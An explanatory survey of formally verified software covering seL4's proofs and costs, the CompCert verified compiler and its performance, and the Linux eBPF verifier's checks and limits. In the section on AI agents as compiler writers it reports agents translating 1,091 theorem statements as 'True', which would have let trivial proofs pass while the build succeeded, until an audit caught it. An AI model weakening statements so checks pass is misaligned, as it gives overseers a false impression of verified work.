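The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years, or about 20 with the tools and specifications. Klein's earlier paper, *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives "about twelve" for the kernel proof itself, a figure that probably includes the specifications. It gives around 25 for the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* also gives 25, but as the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification. The table adds up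 to 22.7, so a couple of person-years of abandoned work would fit both descriptions. Toby (2015), a team member, told the project's mailing list to treat the 2014 paper as authoritative.

Reported figures for the effort of writing the kernel differ for a similar reason. The team's 2010 summary, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, gives 30 person-months instead of 26 because it includes four for the abstract specification.

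The proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel, or five times excluding the tools and specifications. It was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for each line of C. Later proofs about security, faster message passing, system configuration and the binary took another 8.5 person-years.

The team estimated that proving a similar kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including development of the kernel itself. Klein had earlier estimated 10, "maybe 8", assuming the same people and the existing tools. A standard cost model predicts 4 person-years for ordinary development of a kernel this size, so a repeat would take about twice the effort of building one without a proof. Both figures are estimates, and the first attempt took more than five times as long as the model predicts, measured in person-years.

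Designing for proof doesn't seem to have slowed the programmers down. They finished the kernel in 2.2 person-years, while a team in Karlsruhe needed about 6 for a comparable kernel called Pistachio, despite having built one before. Klein and colleagues credit the Haskell prototype for the speed and recommend the method even to projects that don't plan a proof.

### Bugs and running speed

The first refinement proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications. Roughly half corrected bugs, such as missing checks on user input or side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. The rest made the proof easier.

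The team found 160 bugs in the C code. Early use, including student projects, had exposed 16 of them before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed the other 144. Most were typing errors, misread specifications or places that a programmer had forgotten to update. In one case, the interrupt controller used 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one line of code checked for zero. Many of these simple mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole. These numbers are a less fair comparison of proof and testing than those from the SHOLIS project, because nobody had tested the C code as thoroughly as a commercial supplier would before a release.

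The proof slowed the kernel only slightly. Programs on a microkernel constantly send each other messages, so designers judge the kernel mainly by how quickly it delivers them. On the same processor, OKL4, a related kernel with hand-tuned assembly code for this job, delivered a message in 206 cycles, and the proved version of seL4 took 227. In the 1970s, a project at UCLA simplified its kernel's code to make a proof easier, and the kernel ended up about ten times slower.

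seL4 gets this speed from a "fast path", 287 lines of heavily optimised C that handle the commonest kinds of message. It took 224 cycles before anyone had proved it. The proof then exposed a few defects in rare cases, and the extra checks that fixed them raised the figure to 259, which later optimisation brought down to 227. The team also had an unproved version that took 188 cycles. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to proving its optimisations, but doubted that small gains on one generation of processors would always justify the work. Much of the remaining speed loss is thus really a labour cost.

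All these timings come from GCC's usual optimisation setting. In 2014, the check that extends the proof to the binary succeeded for only 214 of 266 functions at that setting. At a lower setting, it succeeded for all the functions in the original proof, though not for the newer fast path, and the kernel took 15% to 38% longer on the operations measured.

### Why small changes can be expensive

Every change to the kernel can break the proof. Klein and colleagues couldn't give a general cost for upkeep, but they recorded what individual changes required:

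| Change to the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, written in about a day | 2 to 3 days |
| System call combining several existing ones, written in a day | Under a week |
| Fast path for messages | 5 person-months |
| Redesigned scheduler | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities, affecting under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

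Reply capabilities took a striking amount of work to verify because of how seL4 reuses memory. Before reusing a region, the kernel must check that nothing in the system still refers to the old contents. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel makes a single comparison to check whether the capability for that region has any "children" in a tree of capabilities.

This is safe only because several invariants hold. Every object in use has a capability somewhere, and a capability for an object inside a region always sits below the region's own capability in the tree. If one object refers to another, the kernel can also find the first from the second. A mistake in any operation that creates or moves capabilities could make the comparison unsafe, even if the code that reuses memory hasn't changed.

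A reply capability lets a program answer one message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before the team added this feature, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Now it also did so in the middle of message passing, and the team had to prove that the conditions held on many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions did not hold, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change the invariants and prove the changed ones again for the whole kernel. The proof work for reply capabilities took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

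A kernel with m operations and n invariants needs about m × n proofs that an operation preserves an invariant. A new operation adds n of these, and a new invariant adds m. If both numbers double, the work quadruples.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, found a similar pattern in their own records. The effort behind a proof rose in proportion to its length, and its length rose with the square of the size of the statement proved. Heiser concludes that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. This goes a little further than the data, which cover the statements of individual lemmas and exclude definitions that their proofs never use. If so, splitting a program with a specification of size n into k equal, independent modules would ideally cut the work to 1/k, since k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Microkernels benefit little because everything separable has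 already been moved out of the kernel, and the parts that remain depend heavily on each other.

The proof files grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and well over a million by 2026, while the kernel still has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Much of this growth comes from proofs of new properties and for new processors, so it overstates the work needed to maintain existing proofs. The proof also reduces maintenance, since the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the proved code.

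Barry (2026) reports that engineers at Proofcraft needed new proof techniques to extend the security proofs to 64-bit Arm chips. The techniques were needed to handle virtual processors and floating-point units, whose contents can stay in hardware registers after the kernel switches to another program.

Large features can go years without a proof. By 2017 seL4 had a version for "mixed-criticality" systems. This version enforces limits on processor time so that, for example, a car's safety functions can share a chip with less important software. Proofcraft finished proving its functional correctness only in 2026, and only for RISC-V processors. Anyone who needed the feature before then had to run an unproved kernel.

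### Assumptions and unproved versions

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were all correct. The binary check removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct. The proof still assumes that the kernel handles the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores address translations. The team checks this by ordinary testing.

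Hardware doesn't always behave as the model assumes. The team saw one development board deliver interrupts that the kernel had switched off, which cannot happen in the model. The model also doesn't represent time, so the confidentiality proof doesn't rule out leaks through how long operations take.

The proofs apply to particular configurations. seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them, and seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports the proofs completed in 2026:

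| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on one board | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, hosting other operating systems | Proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, since 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, except the fast path | Proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved, since 2026 | Not proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the fast path | Not proved |
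| Any processor, several cores | Not proved | Not proved |

No version of seL4 has a proof of the start-up code, the debugging interfaces or the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. Even when a processor family is supported, the proof may cover only some of its boards. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists five RISC-V boards that can run seL4, only one of which had a proof in 2024.

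In the second half of 2026, the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 to fix problems in unproved configurations. The AI company Anthropic had reported a number of these problems. Before the release, the foundation also audited the code in proved configurations that the proofs don't cover. Some of the changes affected security, and the foundation advised users to upgrade.

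## CompCert: a proved compiler and the speed of its code

SPARK's proofs and most of seL4's are about source code, but a processor runs the machine code a compiler makes from it. A compiler bug can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one, an error called miscompilation. According to CompCert's manual, this hardly matters in everyday software, because the source already has far more bugs than the compiler adds. It matters much more after somebody has spent years proving the source correct.

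The seL4 team checked the binary that GCC had produced from one program. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria instead wrote most of a C compiler, CompCert, in the proof assistant Rocq, and proved that this part preserves the meaning of every program it translates. The first public version came out in 2008.

### What the theorem covers

Let Beh(S) be the set of behaviours that the rules of C allow for a source program S, and Beh(A) the set of behaviours of the assembly program A that CompCert makes from it. If S has no undefined behaviour, the theorem is:

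```
compile(S) = OK(A)   ⟹   Beh(A) ⊆ Beh(S)
```

If the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the compiled program A can do only what the source program S was allowed to do. If somebody has also proved that every behaviour of S belongs to a set Σ of acceptable ones, then Beh(A) ⊆ Beh(S) ⊆ Σ, so every behaviour of A is acceptable too.

A behaviour records the program's inputs and outputs, including its accesses to hardware through variables marked "volatile", and how the program ends, if it does. It does not include running time or memory use, so a correctly compiled program can still be too slow or run out of memory.

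The two sets needn't be equal, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, C, like Ada, doesn't fix the order of two function calls in one expression, and the compiled program only has to follow one of the possible orders.

The condition about undefined behaviour excludes a lot of real C. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that writes to a third item in a two-item array. CompCert inserts no check, so the write may land in unused space and do no harm, or it may overwrite the function's return address and send the processor somewhere unpredictable. The optimiser may also delete the write if nothing reads the item. The full theorem permits all three outcomes, since the compiled program has to match the source only up to the error. Somebody still has to show that the source is free of such errors, as SPARK's Silver level does for Ada.

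A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. It takes ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs it should.

### Proving a pass or checking its output

The proved part of CompCert works in 15 passes, with 8 intermediate languages between C and assembly. Early passes choose an order of evaluation and make explicit the conversions that C leaves implicit. Later passes break expressions into single instructions, remove useless or repeated computations, and decide which values to keep in the processor's registers. Each language has a mathematical definition. For each pass, the researchers proved a simulation between the program before and after it, much like those for seL4. The whole chain preserves behaviour if every pass does.

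One way to make a compiler pass trustworthy is to prove that its algorithm is correct for every program it could receive. The other is to prove only the correctness of a small checker, which compares the pass's output with its input each time the compiler runs. CompCert has used the second method for register allocation since 2013.

Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, show how such a checker works for scheduling, which reorders instructions to keep the processor busy. They develop Chamois, a version of CompCert with more optimisations. In their example, the unproved scheduler receives the instructions on the left and returns those on the right:

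```
r1 := a × b        r3 := a − b
r3 := a − b        r4 := a × b
r2 := r1 + c       r2 := r4 + c
```

The checker runs both versions with symbols instead of numbers and finds that in both, r2 is (a × b) + c and r3 is a − b. The versions differ in r1 and r4, but no later code reads those, so the checker accepts the new order. It also tracks instructions that can fail. The scheduler may move a division from before a branch to after it, but not from after to before, because the program might then divide by zero in a case where the original never divided.

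Comparing two short formulas is much easier than finding a good order, and proof-carrying code relies on the same asymmetry. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) measured how much labour is saved by checking a compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct. Rinard supervised an AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, while it wrote the same optimisations for a small compiler in Lean using each method. Removing unreachable code took the agent 18 minutes when a checker would examine the output, and almost six hours and over 4,000 lines of proof when it had to prove the pass itself. Across three experiments, proving the pass took 8 to 20 times as long. The ratio fell to about four when time spent improving the checker was included, but the comparison leaves out the work of building the original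 checker.

The proved passes also ran more slowly, because the agent chose simple algorithms that were easier to reason about. This didn't matter for small programs, since a proved pass needs no checking afterwards. But on the benchmark that took longest to compile, one proved pass took nearly ten times as long as the unproved version and its check combined.

### The C it accepts, and the stages outside the proof

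CompCert restricts programmers much less than SPARK does. It accepts nearly all of the 1999 C standard and parts of the 2011 one, including recursion, goto statements and dynamic memory. It can accept this much because its theorem guarantees only that the translation is correct, not that the program is. CompCert's description of its dialect lists the main exceptions. It has no complex numbers or variable-length arrays, and a program can't examine a pointer one byte at a time. Inline assembly is off by default, and jumps between functions with setjmp and longjmp may not work. The dialect is safer than standard C in one respect, because it defines signed integers to wrap around when they overflow.

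Early users had to do without more of the C language. According to its release notes, CompCert added full support for goto in 2009, 64-bit integers in 2013, and a formal definition of bit fields, which pack several values into one word, only in 2021.

The manual puts the proved share of the compiler's algorithms at about 90%:

| Stage | Assurance |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing (including files, expanding macros) | None from CompCert, which calls an external tool |
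| Parsing | Proved since 2014 |
| Type-checking and simplifying the C | Mostly unproved |
| Translating simplified C to assembly, with all optimisations | Proved |
| Assembling and linking | External tools, whose output a separate program called Valex can check |

Nobody has a mathematical specification of preprocessing, so it cannot be proved correct. The guarantee also requires that CompCert compile the whole program, but CompCert has no C library of its own. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested CompCert against other compilers. In 35 test records, the results disagreed because code compiled by CompCert had passed data structures to functions compiled by GCC, which uses a different convention for passing them.

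The best-known evidence that the proof prevents real bugs is a random-testing study from 2011. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler had bugs in its middle stages, where optimisation happens, but the testing found none there in CompCert. The study is old and the other compilers have changed since, but it tested the proof's claim directly. CompCert's developers still use random testing. Monniaux and Boulmé describe running Csmith on their own version in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022).

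### Effort and running speed

The first proved version of CompCert contained 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years, spread over five years. By 2018, Kästner and colleagues counted 100,000 lines and six person-years. In version 3.17, released in February 2026, the parts needed for ordinary 64-bit PC processors come to 149,038 lines, including the compiler's own code. Both effort figures are below the 11 person-years spent on seL4's two refinement proofs. One likely reason is that a compiler only turns one text into another, so the proof doesn't have to deal with interrupts or the state of the hardware.

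The larger drawback is slower compiled code. Every new optimisation needs a proof or a proved checker, so CompCert has fewer optimisations than GCC, and the official version still has none for loops. On 64-bit Arm processors, according to its manual, CompCert's code runs at about 90% of the speed of GCC 11's code at optimisation level 1, and at roughly twice the speed of GCC's code with optimisation off. Most released software uses level 2 or higher, though.

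Bonneau and colleagues compared Chamois, with its added optimisations, to GCC at level 2. The table shows the change in processor cycles, so a positive number means that Chamois's code was slower:

| Processor | Average | Best program | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A53 | +10% | −23% | +87% |
| Kalray KV3 | +8% | −13% | +88% |
| Intel Xeon | +21% | −3% | +189% |
| Rocket (RISC-V) | +29% | 0% | +184% |

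Wang and colleagues timed the official version against GCC 15.2, also at level 2, on a desktop processor. Across 29 small programs, CompCert's code took about 26% longer. The slowdown varied widely on larger programs. The database SQLite ran 1% slower, while a simulation of particle transport took more than twice as long, though each figure comes from a single measurement. Programs that spend their time in numerical loops seem to slow down the most.

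In *Joint a formally verified C compiler with seL4?*, a mailing-list thread from 2015, Gernot Heiser reported that the seL4 operating-system kernel ran significantly slower when compiled with CompCert, although less demanding code did quite well. Joining the kernel's proof to the compiler's would have been difficult anyway, because the teams had used different proof assistants and written separate definitions of C.

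### Aircraft and power stations

In some industries CompCert makes programs faster, because the compiler it replaces runs with optimisation switched off.

Airbus engineers draw most of their flight-control software as diagrams. A code generator turns these into long sequences of C fragments from a small library of operations, such as additions and filters. For the most critical software, aviation rules require engineers to trace the machine code back to the source. An unoptimised compiler turns each operation into one of a few fixed patterns of instructions, so engineers need to test each pattern thoroughly only once. An optimiser would merge neighbouring operations, and the fixed patterns would be lost.

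The patterns waste time. To add two numbers, unoptimised code loads both from memory, adds them and stores the result, even if the next operation needs it. CompCert usually keeps all three values in registers, so only the add remains of the four instructions.

*Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial on about 2,500 files resembling real flight software. CompCert lowered worst-case execution times, which are safe upper limits calculated by an analysis tool, by 12.0%. Airbus's usual compiler would have lowered them by 18.4% with full optimisation, which the verification process ruled out, so CompCert delivered about two-thirds of that gain. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues) describes a second trial, with about 3,600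 files, in which the average worst-case time per task fell by 10.6% and the code shrank by 13.8%. Parts of the program that mostly wait for hardware hardly improved.

The engine maker MTU had a similar experience with controllers for the diesel generators that supply nuclear plants in an emergency. Its engineers kept finding new bugs in their old compiler, and they had to evaluate each one and sometimes change their code. Kästner and colleagues, who include staff from MTU and from CompCert's vendor, AbsInt, report that switching to CompCert lowered the calculated processor load by about 28% and the worst-case use of stack memory by about 40%. Only one construct in the C source had to change, but MTU already wrote in a very restricted style, without unions or bit fields and almost entirely with integers. Its engineers also had to write some interrupt handling in assembly, and they used a separate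 analyser, Astrée, to prove that the source had no undefined behaviour.

Certification took much longer than the experiments. CompCert first earned credit towards the certification of critical avionics software in early 2026, for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, and the project describes the work as "a huge effort". AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* explains that formal verification of the source can now replace some of the tests that engineers run on the machine code.

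Replacing unproved compiler code with proved code can also make the compiled program faster. At Framatome, which builds protection systems for nuclear reactors, generated C code spends much of its time copying small data structures. CompCert left these copies unchanged through all its optimisations, and an unproved routine then expanded them into instructions. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a proved replacement that merges neighbouring copies and moves more bytes at a time. The code that routes input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, or 1.90 times once the code generator also sorted its variables. The change also shrank the trusted base, because very little unproved expansion code remained. Framatome has not yet built the change into its product.

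### Why most C programmers use something else

Outside these industries, few people compile with CompCert. In *Where does CompCert fall short?*, a discussion on a forum for Rocq users, one contributor points out that for a big technology company, code that runs 3% faster cuts the cost of running it by 3%, while compiler bugs cost almost nothing. By that reasoning, such a company would not accept code that runs 10% or 25% slower. GCC and its rival Clang also support many more language features and give programmers better error messages and tools for measuring performance.

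Sticking with GCC out of habit is partly rational. A lot of working C breaks the standard somewhere, and CompCert's theorem doesn't cover such code. The code's owners may care more that GCC has compiled similar code for decades than about a proof that doesn't apply to it. Another contributor reported that a friend who writes C professionally considered the missing features disqualifying, and thought that tools that check for errors while a program runs would bring most of the benefit without the difficult proofs.

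Cost is another obstacle. GCC and Clang are free, but a business has to buy the commercial version of CompCert. The licence summary on CompCert's code repository limits the public version to evaluation, research, education and personal use.

Those who replied mostly concede the point for ordinary software. The same discussion mentions fighter aircraft and space probes, where one failure can be very expensive. The objection about nonstandard code also doesn't apply to users whose source has been proved free of undefined behaviour, and they are the ones who would have the most work wasted by a compiler bug. Heiser recommended CompCert for programs that run on seL4, as a way to stop worrying about compiler bugs.

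### AI agents as compiler writers

CompCert's speed deficit comes largely from a shortage of people to write proofs, and AI agents have begun to do this work. Wang and colleagues report that one expert, directing many agents running OpenAI models, translated CompCert's proved core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction.

The agents' most alarming mistake was translating 1,091 theorem statements as "True", which Lean would have accepted with a trivial proof. The software had built without errors. Other agents found the problem in an audit that compared the translation with the original, before most of the proof work had begun.

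Wang and colleagues then gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean version produce faster code while keeping the correctness theorem. It added three new optimisations with proofs, including loop unrolling and instruction scheduling. The 29 small programs ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, closing a little over half of the gap to GCC. The agent had tuned its changes on those programs, so others may gain less. Compiling also took about twice as long as with the original. Given the same time on the Rocq version, the agent added no new proved optimisations and achieved a 2.3% speedup.

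## eBPF: automatic checking before code enters the Linux kernel

eBPF programmers don't have to write the contracts, invariants or proofs that SPARK, seL4 and CompCert depend on. They submit compiled code to the Linux kernel, where a checker called the verifier automatically accepts or rejects it. They don't write a specification either, because every program must follow the same rules: use memory safely, release whatever it locks or borrows, and finish. The main drawbacks for programmers are lost expressivity and time spent on rejected programs.

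eBPF exists because people want to change what a kernel does without rebuilding or restarting it. Linux also has loadable kernel modules for this purpose, but a simple mistake in one can crash the whole machine. An eBPF program attaches to a chosen point in the kernel and runs whenever execution gets there, for example when a network packet arrives. Companies use such programs to route and filter traffic, trace performance problems and enforce security rules. Programmers write them in C or Rust, and a compiler translates them into bytecode, a simple instruction set with 11 registers. If the verifier accepts the bytecode, the kernel turns it into machine code and runs it with no further checks on memory safety.

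### How the verifier works

The verifier steps through the bytecode without knowing the inputs. For each register it records a type, such as a plain number, a pointer into a packet, or a pointer into a "map" (a table that the kernel keeps for the program). *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the five records it also keeps of a number's possible values. Four are ranges, one for each combination of signed or unsigned and 64 or 32 bits. The fifth is a pattern of known and unknown bits. The pattern 01x0, where x is the unknown bit, allows only 4 and 6, so the verifier can narrow a range of 2–6 to 4–6.

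Each instruction updates these records. Adding 10 to a register with the range 2 to 6 changes the range to 12 to 16. At a branch such as "if r1 > 10", the verifier follows both directions unless it can rule one out. If r1 has the range 5 to 15, the range becomes 11 to 15 where the condition is true and 5 to 10 where it is false. At each instruction that reads or writes memory, the verifier checks that the register used as the address holds a pointer and that every possible offset stays inside the memory it points to. The verifier rejects the program if a check fails on any path.

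Twenty branches in a row can produce a million paths, so the verifier also prunes paths. If it returns to an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers, it stops exploring that path.

The verifier rejects whatever it cannot show to be safe, so it also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example. A program writes a record of n bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then writes a second record of at most 800 − n bytes directly after it. The second record always fits, because it ends at byte n + (800 − n) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier does not track how one register relates to another. It keeps separate ranges for the second record's starting point and length, both 0 to 800, adds them to get 0 to 1,600, and rejects the program.

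### How a correct check gets lost

Some rejections are harder to understand because the source code contains exactly the check that the verifier needs. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, analyse a program from the question site Stack Overflow that reads the destination port of a UDP packet. The UDP header comes after either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header. Simplified, the code is:

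```
if (ipv4_hdr)  udph = ipv4_hdr + 20
else           udph = ipv6_hdr + 40
if (udph + 8 > data_end)  return
port = udph->dest
```

The third line makes sure that the 8-byte UDP header lies inside the packet, so the read on the fourth line looks safe. At one point the verifier had recorded that register 5 pointed 34 bytes into the packet and that the first 42 bytes were readable, which covers the header.

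But the compiler had merged the two branches in a way that hid the pointer. On another path, register 5 held the plain number 40, so the bounds check compared the number 48 with the packet's end, which proves nothing about memory. The next instruction used register 5 as an address, and the verifier rejected the program with "R5 invalid mem access 'scalar'". The message identifies the read, but the problem began earlier, where the register stopped holding a packet pointer. The eventual fix changed the compiler's output without changing the program's logic.

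*Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in Cilium, a widely used networking system for clusters of servers. The kernel's headers declare the start of a packet as a 32-bit integer, although it stands for a pointer. The compiler therefore copied it with a 32-bit instruction, and the verifier treated the copy as a plain number. Cilium's developers had to replace the C expression with inline assembly, which the compiler doesn't optimise.

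### Limits on size, loops and data

The verifier needs limits, or a large program could keep it running indefinitely. According to eBPF Docs, before Linux 5.2 a program could contain at most about 4,000 instructions, and the verifier would process at most about 128,000 while checking it. Both limits are now one million. An instruction counts toward the second limit each time the verifier processes it, so a fairly short program with many branches can exceed that limit.

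The earliest versions of the verifier accepted no loops, so programmers had the compiler write out every pass as separate code. Linux has accepted loops with a provable bound since 2019, but the verifier still checks them one pass at a time, so two nested loops of 1,000 passes each exceed the limit. Programmers can instead call a kernel function that does the looping, but they then have to rewrite an ordinary loop into a special form.

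*SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) describes an attempt to remove this restriction. If a counter starts at 0 and rises by one until it reaches 1,000, the verifier can give it the range 0 to 999 and check the loop's body for all those values at once, in two visits instead of 1,000. At first this made some programs harder to check. When another register changed irregularly, the verifier treated every pass as a possible exit with a different value in that register, so it had to follow a thousand exits instead of one. Zingerman solved this by counting the passes, so that the verifier follows the exit only once.

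In a trial on 6,705 programs, 382 needed more than 10,000 steps. Of these, 89 needed less than half as many steps as before, and another 54 needed 10% to 50% fewer. But 38 programs that the old verifier had accepted now failed. The change also affects several parts of the verifier, which makes it hard to reason about.

An eBPF program also gets only 512 bytes of stack and may hold only one lock at a time. It can't freely allocate memory or follow chains of pointers, so linked lists and trees are difficult to implement. *ePass* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that programs for processor scheduling and caching need such structures, and that recent systems provide them by adding special kernel functions.

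### What rejections cost developers

Zheng and colleagues reproduced 235 rejections to find out what causes them. In 191 cases the repair changed the program's source, and they class these as program bugs. Common bugs were using an unchecked number as an offset or length, or leaving a packet bound unchecked on one of several paths. In the other 44 cases the source was correct, and 18 needed a change in the compiler or its settings, 14 in the environment, and 12 in the verifier.

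The 19% rate of false rejections applies only to the study's sample. The researchers collected 936 reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub issues, GitHub fixes and the kernel's own tests, and kept the 235 that still failed with one particular kernel and compiler. People seldom post about errors they can fix in a minute, and some kernel tests are designed to be rejected. The classification also probably undercounts false rejections, since a safe program that somebody rewrote to satisfy the verifier would count as a program bug. The study doesn't show what share of correct programs the verifier rejects, because the sample excluded programs that loaded without trouble.

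Jia, Qin and colleagues looked specifically for rewrites of this kind. They searched the histories of Cilium and other well-known eBPF projects and found 72 changes in which developers had altered a safe program because the verifier rejected it. With two more cases from research projects, the workarounds were:

| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a large program | 27 |
| Steering the compiler towards code the verifier accepts | 22 |
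| Restructuring code to help the verifier track values | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewriting a standard function | 1 |

The researchers selected these changes because something had gone wrong, so the changes can't be used to estimate a rate either, but they show the work involved. BMC, which speeds up the Memcached data store by caching inside the kernel, needed two programs in principle, but its developers had to split them into seven, which call one another in sequence and pass data through maps. They also had to limit how much data BMC could handle, although the code already checked its bounds correctly. The verifier's limits have risen since then.

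The error messages also make rejections harder to fix. Nearly half of the rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced returned the same general error code. The most frequent message, about an invalid "scalar" access, had nine root causes.

An eBPF program can need maintenance even if nobody has changed it. Linux normally promises not to break existing software, but Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier* that this promise doesn't cover eBPF programs and that new kernels do break them. Some verifier bugs exist only in certain kernel versions, so a program that has to run on all of those versions must avoid the bugs in each.

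Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a bug of this sort that caused an outage. Suppose a register's bit pattern shows that it must hold 15, but its recorded range is still 0 to 15. The test "r1 ≤ 10" can't succeed, but an older verifier checked only the range, so it followed the branch and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining that range with the bit pattern then gave a lower bound of 15 and an upper bound of 10. The verifier later detected the contradiction and reset the register to "any value", so it could reject the program over code that would never run.

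Developers patched this case, but others kept appearing for more than three years. In one incident, valid Cilium programs failed to load after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections. Vishwanathan and colleagues have designed a check that finds every such contradiction and drops the impossible path, with an average overhead of about 1.5%. Its central operation, which they proved correct, is already in the main Linux kernel.

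### Helper functions and a growing verifier

When the verifier can't accept what a program needs to do, kernel developers often add a helper function that does it instead. Helpers are the main way around the verifier's limits in eBPF. They are ordinary kernel code, and the verifier checks the arguments a program passes to them but not the code inside.

*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) argues that letting eBPF programs call unchecked helper functions defeats the purpose of the checking. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding about 50 every two years. A third of the helpers could reach more than 500 other kernel functions. The researchers wrote an eBPF program that passed the verifier and then crashed the kernel by giving a helper a structure with an invalid pointer hidden inside. Another program that passed the verifier used nested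 calls to the looping helper. The researchers let it run for 800 seconds and calculated that a larger version could run for millions of years before terminating.

The verifier has grown as well, because most new features need new checks. *SoK*, a 2025 study of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, counts more than 22,000 lines in the verifier in Linux 6.11, eleven times as many as in the first version. Jia, Sahu and colleagues found 40 security-related bugs that developers fixed in 2021 and 2022, of which 22 were in the verifier and 18 in helpers.

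One serious bug came from pruning. If a program adds register 2 to a pointer in register 1, the resulting address depends on both, so the verifier must compare both before it treats two states as equivalent. In certain programs, the verifier left register 2 out of the comparison. It could then skip a path on which register 2 moved the pointer outside the memory it was allowed to access, and an attacker could use this to read and write kernel memory.

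Huang and colleagues report that an automated testing service had found 325 memory errors in the eBPF subsystem since 2016, more than half of them since 2023. Programs that had passed the verifier triggered all of them. Such tests deliberately generate strange programs, though. In public eBPF programs, the researchers could fully prove the safety of all but 1.6% to 3.7% of memory operations. Linux developers have responded mainly by giving up on letting ordinary users load eBPF programs, so the verifier now protects the kernel more from administrators' mistakes than from attackers.

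Nobody has proved the whole verifier sound. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) calls such a proof a huge undertaking, partly because the code changes so much with every kernel release. A tool called Agni proves that the verifier's arithmetic and branch rules are sound, and kernel developers run it routinely. But its proofs assume that each state describes at least one possible value, so they didn't cover the contradictory states behind the Cilium outage.

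### Moving checks to run time

Jia, Qin and colleagues propose dropping the verifier for large programs. In their system, Rex, programmers write kernel extensions in Rust without "unsafe" blocks, and the Rust compiler enforces memory and type safety. A library wraps the helper functions in safe interfaces. Rex handles whatever is hard to establish in advance at run time. It checks how much stack a program uses, and a timer stops a program that runs too long. A stopped program might still be holding a lock, so Rex releases everything the program had acquired.

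Without a limit on how much code a checker can check, programmers no longer need the workarounds in the table. Rex programs ran about as fast as eBPF ones in the researchers' tests, and their Rust version of BMC was simpler than the original. However, the trusted base now includes the Rust compiler, which is far larger than the verifier. Jia, Qin and colleagues suggest keeping eBPF for small programs such as packet filters, which rarely run into the verifier's limits.

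ePass, the system that Xiang and colleagues presented to kernel developers in December 2025, keeps the verifier and inserts run-time checks into the bytecode. One example is a loop that calls a helper 1,000 times. ePass adds a counter that goes up by the number of instructions in each pass, and a test that stops the program safely if the total exceeds a million. The modified program still has to pass the verifier, so a mistake in ePass shouldn't let unsafe bytecode through.

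### Proofs that the kernel checks

Proof-carrying code began with packet filters for an earlier version of this technology, and it has now come back. Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, presents a system called BCF, which was also the subject of a prize-winning conference paper, *Prove It to the Kernel*. BCF asks for a proof only when the ordinary verifier gets stuck. The process has four steps:

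1. The verifier goes back over the instructions that led to the failed check and records exactly what they compute, without approximating.
2. It turns this into a formula that can be true only if the program can really reach that point and break the rule.
3. An automatic prover outside the kernel shows that the formula can never be true, and writes out a proof.
4. The kernel checks the proof and carries on from where it stopped.

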